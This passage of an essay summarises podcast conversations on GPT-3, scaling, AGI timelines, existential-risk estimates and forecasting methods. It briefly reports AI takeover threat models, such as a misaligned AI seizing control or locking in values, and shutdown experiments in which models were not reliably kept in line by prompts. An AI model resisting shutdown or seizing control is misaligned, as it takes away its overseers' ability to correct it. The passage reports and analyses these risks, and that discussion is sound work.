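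Bach then weakened his own contrast with a thought experiment in which one program turns everything a robot senses into a story about the robot, GPT-3 continues the story, and another program turns the continuation into movements. "Is this not an intelligent system?" he asked. He thought the system would still lack lasting memory, because GPT-3 forgets everything after each request. He also thought that GPT-3, unlike a mind, did not aim for a fully coherent picture of the world. Engineers might fill both gaps. He suspected that a model could eventually work out physics from text alone, since books describe it, although GPT-3 was still far from this after reading more than anyone could in a lifetime.

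Sutskever likewise bet that AI would not need a body, because the vast amount of text on the internet could make up for the lack of one. He thought taking actions was important, but the actions did not have to be physical.

In Thorstad's later cancer-cure test, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-3, kept to a limit that its order didn't state. This is a small piece of evidence for the link between prediction and understanding. The model's refusal doesn't settle what it understands, but the refusal is hard to explain by the crude word association that Bach had in mind.

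### Vance on alien minds

Vance, an AI engineer, thought people commonly picture AIs as much more alike than they will be. In Clearer Thinking's *Can the economy grow indefinitely?* (2022), she argued that because a sufficiently large and fast computer can compute anything computable, people with advanced enough technology will be able to build any physically possible mind, including that of any alien in science fiction. She suggested that "alien summoning magic" might be a better name for AI.

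She thought treating machines as human-like was a related mistake. In her view, GPT-3 differs more from a person than a person does from a rat or an insect.

Greenberg asked whether AIs might still converge in some respects. He had seen an image classifier tested on a drawing that people see as either a young or an old woman, depending on how it is rotated. The classifier's answer changed at about the same angle as his own perception did, though nobody had trained it to match human perception. On the other hand, the faint noise that makes classifiers mislabel images doesn't fool people. Vance agreed that some image networks are similar in some ways to the human visual system, but thought people exaggerate any resemblance because they want machines to be like them. She did not expect AIs in general to converge, and she didn't say whether they would develop the same abilities.

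Her argument shows how varied AIs could be, but companies that train similar networks on the same web pages may well end up with similar systems. Those systems will also have learned from human writing. Greenberg's worry holds whether AIs turn out varied or similar. He said people trust a friend because they know roughly how the friend's mind works, and that it would be dangerous to trust an AI merely because it has always been nice.

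### Memorising and generalising

Greenberg asked Sutskever how GPT-3 avoids overfitting. A squiggly line drawn through ten points on a graph fits them all but will probably predict the eleventh badly, and a model with 175 billion parameters seems flexible enough to overfit in the same way. Sutskever answered that GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it had more data than parameters. He added that even networks with far more parameters than data often work well, because the training procedure favours some solutions over others.

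Greenberg then asked whether GPT-3 was memorising or generalising, since it could recite exact sentences from famous books and also write sentences that appear nowhere on Google. Sutskever said the two are compatible, and used Bayesian inference to explain why. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives every candidate function a starting weight, throws out those that conflict with the data, and predicts with a weighted average of the rest.

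Suppose that in the data, an input of 1 gives 1 and an input of 2 gives 2. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2) both fit perfectly, but at x = 3 they give 3 and 5. If these are the only candidates and f starts with a weight of 0.9, the prediction is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2. Both functions have memorised the data, yet the prediction stays close to the simple pattern because f had the larger starting weight.

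Sutskever said that a real network only approximates this. His example removes the apparent contradiction but doesn't explain why GPT-3's training favours good solutions. He also suggested that people consider memorising a bad sign partly because they find it unpleasant.

### Scaling and its limits

Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that GPT-3 could not have been built five years earlier. Two of the three reasons he gave were computing power and the transformer, a network design from late 2017. Training GPT-3 took thousands of graphics chips running for weeks. The transformer let it take in about 2,000 words before predicting the next one, whereas the older recurrent networks had never managed more than about 100. Nixon had explained that recurrent networks read words one after another, while a transformer processes them in parallel, which suits graphics chips.

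The third obstacle was disbelief. Sutskever thought researchers underestimate neural networks because they run into the limitations of current ones every day. They also used to compare methods on fixed datasets, where a bigger network gains little because it also needs more data.

Greenberg read from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton arguing that general methods that use more computing power beat human cleverness in the long run. Sutskever agreed only in part. He saw the transformer as a clever human idea that was valuable because it kept improving with more computing power. He said that "really good simple methods that scale" are what matter.

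He considered it "undeniable that we will go extremely far", but expected gaps in what the models could do if developers only made them larger. For example, he doubted that a much larger GPT would beat the world chess champion unless someone had happened to put a lot of excellent chess games online. Nixon had argued more generally that a model that imitates human text should struggle to do better than the people who wrote it. DeepMind's AlphaGo had got past this limit by playing against itself and keeping the strategies that won.

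Greenberg doubted Nixon's claim that learning by imitation puts a ceiling on what a language model can do. He said a model can average out individual people's mistakes and learn from far more examples than anyone could read. Nixon conceded that a system that wrote as well as the best humans, but vastly faster, would be superintelligent in a sense. He also expected researchers to find something like self-play for language, so his ceiling applied only to models that learn by imitation.

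Sutskever also said that GPT-3 could talk about almost any topic, but that people know their few topics more deeply and don't make some of its mistakes. People are also "extremely selective" about what they read, he said, whereas GPT-3 improved by training on random web pages. Greenberg suggested that people also learn from much less information. Sutskever thought the fair comparison was between a 20-year-old and a model that has finished training, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

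Sutskever disagreed with critics who said that neural networks can't reason with symbols. He replied that GPT-3 did much better at maths when researchers asked it to show its steps, and that the brain is itself a neural network. Greenberg asked whether brains might still do something different in kind, and Sutskever admitted that they might do something considerably better. He cited a study in which researchers needed an artificial network with 100,000 connections to imitate one biological neuron. He concluded that human-level AI might take more computing power than people guess, but he did not conclude that it is impossible.

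Bach was less committed to scaling. He would not have tried to build something like a human mind by starting from a bigger GPT-3, and he expected such systems to hit their limits sooner than some other approaches. But he had no proof of this, and he disagreed with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, who thought the limits were obvious. Bach said he was "frustrated that these systems are so powerful".

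Bach hoped for a "third wave" of AI that could write programs as easily as it adjusts parameters, create languages and work more closely with people. Greenberg asked whether Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, was a step in that direction. Bach was unsure. He called Codex a major achievement, but compared its skill to looking up answers on a programmers' forum it had memorised, and doubted that it would invent the next AI algorithm.

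Sutskever's view that bigger models would still have gaps extended beyond GPT-3. Three years later, he was still asking what machine learning might be missing, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. He gave the example of a man who, by his account, had lost his emotions and then spent hours deciding which socks to wear.

### AGI and the dangers on the way

None of the four guests gave a date for AGI. Nixon said GPT-3 had lengthened his timelines for some routes to AGI and shortened them for others. Systems that improve through self-play now seemed to get less attention, but GPT-3 was more general than any of them, and he thought AGI based on large-scale prediction had moved closer. Vance said AI able to reproduce any possible mind would "probably not" arrive "this decade". Bach gave no timeline and did not discuss takeoff or misalignment.

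Only Sutskever came close to giving a view on takeoff. He expected capabilities to increase gradually, because people see early versions of each one before it works well enough to use, as with self-driving cars in 2022. This is some evidence against sudden jumps in ordinary products, but little evidence about what would happen once AI can do AI research, which neither he nor Greenberg brought up.

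On misalignment, Vance said that people "definitely don't" know how to design a mind that reliably won't kill humans even when it has the power to, and that AI might have that power within a few decades. She said solving this once would not be enough, because anyone with a computer could keep creating other kinds of AI. She noted that humans already struggle to live together even though their DNA is 99.9% identical.

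Greenberg asked Nixon whether models like GPT-3 are inherently hard to control, since the same prompt can produce very different outputs. Nixon agreed that developers were losing track of what their models learn, because they no longer choose the training texts carefully and can't see how the network uses them. He expected developers to filter the outputs with other models and to write prompts that steer the model towards human values. The shutdown experiments that Thorstad reviewed in 2026 suggest that such prompts help but are not reliable.

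In his conversation with Sutskever, Greenberg divided the dangers into three categories. The most immediate was the misuse or bias of existing systems. Sutskever said OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 over the internet instead of releasing the model itself, so that it could monitor them and forbid harmful uses. Greenberg objected that less careful companies would have equally good models a year or two later. Sutskever conceded this and said OpenAI had agreed on shared principles with two competitors, Cohere and AI21. OpenAI had expected propaganda to be a major use of GPT-3 and had looked for it, but found none. Sutskever thought this might simply mean that governments could still hire people cheaply enough.

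Greenberg's next category was concentration of power, such as one company owning 100 million AI workers. Sutskever thought this was a real concern, because the most capable systems need enormous clusters of computers. He defended OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which Greenberg put at 100 times their investment, as a way for the company to avoid being forced to grow as fast as possible.

The last category was a superintelligence that nobody controls. Sutskever called superintelligence "one hell of a thing" and credited effective altruists with thinking about the problem far ahead of its time. He thought unexpected discoveries might make such systems manageable, but that the systems might also be very hard to handle. Greenberg raised the argument that nobody should build them until someone knows how to make them safe. Sutskever said he would comment on this "rather than answer it". He said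 OpenAI had at first favoured publishing its technology openly, then became more careful as it realised how powerful AI would be, and he expected other laboratories to do the same. But he also said "it's not possible to not build AI".

He gave no reason for this, and Greenberg did not ask for one, although the case for building carefully instead of waiting depends on it. Greenberg then raised his own biggest worry, a race between laboratories, and asked whether the leading groups would cooperate. Sutskever thought there was a pretty good chance the Western ones would.

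## Comparing existential risks and forecasting the future

Toby Ord, Ben Todd and William MacAskill discussed doing good and protecting humanity's future on the podcast, and all three treated AI as one danger among several. Peter Wildeford discussed forecasting, which matters for comparing such dangers or predicting when AGI will arrive. None of the four gave a date for AGI.

### Ord's ranking, on air and in his book

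In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six. His best guess for all natural risks together was only one in 10,000 per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes, and species typically last about 10,000 centuries. He considered supervolcanoes the largest natural risk. He put the chance of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in 150 million, partly because astronomers have searched at least 99% of the sky.

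If existential risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would last six centuries on average, and its chance of surviving ten would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

Ord divided the technological risks into current ones, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change, and ones "on the horizon", mainly engineered pandemics and AI. He gave no separate probability for AI on air and barely discussed it. When Greenberg got to AI, he asked whether Ord wanted to mention any other technologies. Ord brought up nanotechnology, and they didn't return to AI.

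AI came up when Ord explained why settling other planets would not make humanity safe. A second planet is a good backup against asteroids, which are unlikely to hit both at once, but he expected an AI catastrophe to reach every settlement. Even if settling space halved the total risk to one in 12 per century, humanity would last only 12 centuries on average.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) ranks the risks much more clearly. It puts the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about one in ten over the next 100 years, which is more than half of his total. It puts the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each.

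*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), a forum post by the user MichaelA, points out that it is unclear what Ord's one in ten estimate for AI covers. Ord mostly describes an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual transition to a future controlled by AI. Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, a range that MichaelA still found surprisingly precise for such a subject.

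In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, Ord described how AI risk had changed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no knowledge of human values. Language models are not inherently agents, and they are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. He thought the challenge was now to make AI care about ethics rather than to give it enough information about ethics. However, competition had become more dangerous, because the race between AI laboratories had become a race between the largest companies in the world.

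### Todd and MacAskill on AI and the long term

Todd thought there was a chance that AI would change the world within our lifetimes as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In Clearer Thinking's *How to use your career to have a large impact* (2021), he was especially concerned about value lock-in. Human leaders die and are replaced, but an AI could last indefinitely and keep pursuing the same goals.

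Greenberg then set out three ways this could happen, and Todd agreed and added examples. One was a single powerful, misaligned AI, the danger Miles had described. In another, people keep control of the AI, and its builders can impose their values on everyone else. Todd compared this to the British Empire, "but more extreme", because Britain had become dominant by industrialising first.

In Greenberg's last scenario, many AIs compete and none can dominate. Those that pursue profit or self-improvement most strongly gradually outcompete the others, until humans no longer control the future. Todd thought this might almost be happening already, as companies that pollute or get people addicted to Facebook hand more and more decisions to algorithms.

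The last two scenarios could be existential catastrophes even if nobody died. Ord, for example, counts an inescapable totalitarian regime as one.

Greenberg asked how Todd answers people who think all this sounds like science fiction when there is so much poverty and disease. Todd said that work on long-term risks can also help people now, as preparing for pandemics does, but conceded that this applies less to AI. Still, he roughly ranked AI first among the four existential risks that 80,000 Hours focused on most, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. He gave no probabilities and did not discuss how fast AI takeoff would be.

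In Clearer Thinking's *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), MacAskill defended longtermism, which he described as the view that improving the long-term future should be a key priority of our time. He said the risks are not tiny, in reply to some critics' claim that longtermism means chasing tiny chances of enormous benefits. He put the chance of a third world war in his lifetime at 20%, or maybe one in three, and the chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation at 0.5%.

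He put the chance of AGI that leads to very rapid technological progress at "one in three or more", and the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe at about 10%. He was more worried about people misusing AI than about AI taking over. It isn't clear whether the 10% assumes that such an AGI arrives. If so, the overall risk is about one in 30 (1/3 × 1/10); otherwise it is about one in ten, the same as in Ord's book.

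Greenberg didn't ask which he meant. He agreed the risks were substantial, but questioned whether one person could do much about them. He said that if someone claims a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a world war, the number is little more than a hunch. He admitted he was uncomfortable with "very made up probabilities".

### Trusting track records

Wildeford distinguished good probabilities from made-up ones by checking how a person's earlier predictions turned out. Clearer Thinking released *Forecasting the things that matter* on 22 October 2022, but he and Greenberg recorded it in late 2021, when the Omicron variant of COVID had just emerged, so his scores date from then.

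Wildeford asked listeners to compare a Harvard graduate whose last five predictions were all wrong with someone who never went to college and got all five right. He would trust the one without the degree. His best real example was Youyang Gu, a data scientist with no background in epidemiology, who built a model of the COVID pandemic and kept correcting it against what happened. Wildeford said that for a long time it was more accurate than the experts' models, including the one the US government used. Greenberg added that the other models later narrowed the gap.

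Greenberg pointed out that a pundit who makes only easy predictions could look better than one who attempts hard ones. Pundits can also excuse almost any miss, because someone who gave an event a 70% chance can say they left a 30% chance that it wouldn't happen. Wildeford agreed that a fair judgment takes many predictions. A columnist who makes three a week would have about 150 after a year. Wildeford would treat that first year as practice, and he described his own as "very atrocious".

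Greenberg also teased Wildeford that it was convenient for a good forecaster to want people to trust good forecasters. Wildeford, then 40th on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting site Metaculus, admitted he was promoting himself a little and told listeners to check the records.

### Prediction markets and Metaculus

A prediction market lets people bet on events. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Over time, good forecasters win money from bad ones and so have more to bet.

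On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points instead of money. While a question is open, visitors see a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus also calculates a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better track records. This version has been more accurate, but the site hides it until the question closes so that people don't copy it.

A prediction market needs enough traders on both sides, so most questions have been about popular subjects such as elections, and fees can make small pricing errors unprofitable to correct. Metaculus can host questions about almost anything, but its users don't lose money when they are wrong. Wildeford recalled a question about Elon Musk that attracted thousands of inexperienced users, whose bad predictions skewed the public forecast.

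### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Greenberg had recorded about 117 predictions on the website PredictionBook. Events he gave a 50% chance had happened 47% of the time, and those he gave 60% had happened 67% of the time. Wildeford had found that his 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the true number 80% of the time, contained it only about 70% of the time. He took this as a sign to make them wider.

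Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but tells nobody anything useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards forecasts that come closer to what happens. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A 98% forecast scores (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 if the event happens and (0.98 − 0)² = 0.9604 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Wildeford's average was 0.159, which is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by always saying 80% (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16). He warned against comparing people's scores unless they had answered very similar questions.

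The Brier score hardly distinguishes between degrees of extreme confidence. Someone who is 99% sure that a disaster won't happen scores 0.9801 if it does, and someone who is 99.99% sure scores 0.9998. A logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would give the second person twice the penalty of the first, 9.2 instead of 4.6. Greenberg thought a scoring rule should penalize that kind of overconfidence about nuclear war.

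However, one extreme miss can permanently ruin a forecaster's logarithmic score. Wildeford's brother, for example, had been extremely confident that the rioters of 6 January 2021 would not get into the Senate building. Wildeford had no firm view on which scoring rule was best, but thought any reasonable one was better than keeping no score.

### Why the arrival of AGI is hard to forecast

The show notes for Wildeford's episode include the question of how anyone can predict when AGI will be created. In the conversation, Greenberg asked only about "a certain technology", and Wildeford gave no date for AGI and did not discuss takeoff or misalignment. As examples of risks to humanity's long-term future, he named nuclear war and pandemics but not AI.

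Greenberg used AI to show why markets struggle with distant questions. Anyone who bets on how fast AI will advance over ten years has their money tied up for all that time. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if AGI exists in ten years. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects 60 cents on average. If other investments earn 5% a year, that is worth only 0.60/1.05¹⁰, or about 37 cents, today. The trader won't buy, even though they think the market underestimates the chance of AGI.

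If the question were settled in one year, the same contract would be worth 57 cents and the trader would buy it. Even someone certain that AGI was coming would pay no more than 61 cents for the ten-year contract, unless the market paid interest. This makes the price a poor guide to the probability. Wildeford thought the existing markets were really useful only for forecasting one or two years ahead.

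Metaculus avoids this problem because forecasters don't have to tie up money. Greenberg suggested using people's past records to judge forecasts that won't be settled for ten years, or ever. This assumes that people who predict next year's events well can also predict AGI well. A reader of MichaelA's post raised the same difficulty about Ord's estimates. Nobody can test Ord's calibration on existential risks, because there are too few of them and most are very unlikely. People can only test it on other events and hope the result carries over.

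Greenberg also pointed out that a technology's arrival date has no obvious default forecast. In a two-candidate election, someone who knows nothing can say 50-50. For an arrival date, forecasters often divide the future into periods and give each a probability, with a last period for "later". Wildeford said they could give every period the same probability, but he didn't know how much to give "later". He called this "kind of an unsolved problem".

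A forecast can also depend on how the forecaster divides up time. Suppose someone knows nothing about when AGI will arrive and gives every period, including "later", an equal chance. If they divide the next 20 years into four five-year periods, they get an 80% chance of AGI within 20 years. With two ten-year periods the chance is 67%, and with a single 20-year period it is 50%. Forecasters therefore need some evidence or judgment about the technology before they start.

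Forecasters also have to say exactly what they are predicting. Wildeford wanted every forecast to have a numerical probability, a deadline and a condition that anyone can check. Instead of saying that driverless cars will probably come soon, he said, someone could say that 20% of taxi rides will be in driverless cars by the end of 2025. He meant this as an illustration, not his own prediction. It still lacks a probability, because the 20% is a share of rides. A complete version would be "a 70% chance that at least 20% of taxi rides will be driverless by the end of 2025".

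Miles's remark that AI safety has a deadline "plausibly in our lifetimes" and Vance's "probably not" about this decade both fail this test. Greenberg mentioned a chart of how people interpret such words, in which "improbable" covers anything from about 1% to 50%. AGI is also harder to define than a share of taxi rides. A forecaster who used Yampolskiy's broader definition would give a later date than one who meant human-level AI, even if they agreed about everything else.

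### Greenberg's doubts about large models

One way to avoid made-up probabilities is to build a numerical model that calculates them from many smaller estimates. Greenberg distrusted large models of this kind. He told Wildeford that he often reaches page 14 of a long analysis, finds a choice he disagrees with, and can't tell how it affects the final answer. He had earlier told MacAskill that the results of models with more than about 15 variables usually seem like random noise to him. If a model depends on 15 independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

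MacAskill had offered a more formal reason for doubt, called the optimizer's curse. When people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, they have probably chosen one they overestimated. Suppose two projects are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The higher estimate will be 12 three times out of four, so it averages 11, even though neither estimate is biased on its own.

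Greenberg expected Wildeford to have more faith in large models than he did, but Wildeford mostly shared his doubts. Wildeford had once misplaced a parenthesis in a complex model, and correcting it made the answer seven times larger. He now preferred to build several simple models, trust none of them very much, and have people discuss the results before reaching a judgment. He also wanted anyone to be able to copy a model, change its assumptions, and see what happens.

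Wildeford had also asked several people to model the same question independently, and their 90% intervals were very different. He therefore suggested treating a 90% interval as a 70% or 80% one.

Greenberg was more comfortable with the basic argument for longtermism because it is simple enough to keep in mind and "poke at". MacAskill's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is also simple, but he gave no calculation for it on the podcast, so a listener who disagrees has no stated assumptions to adjust.
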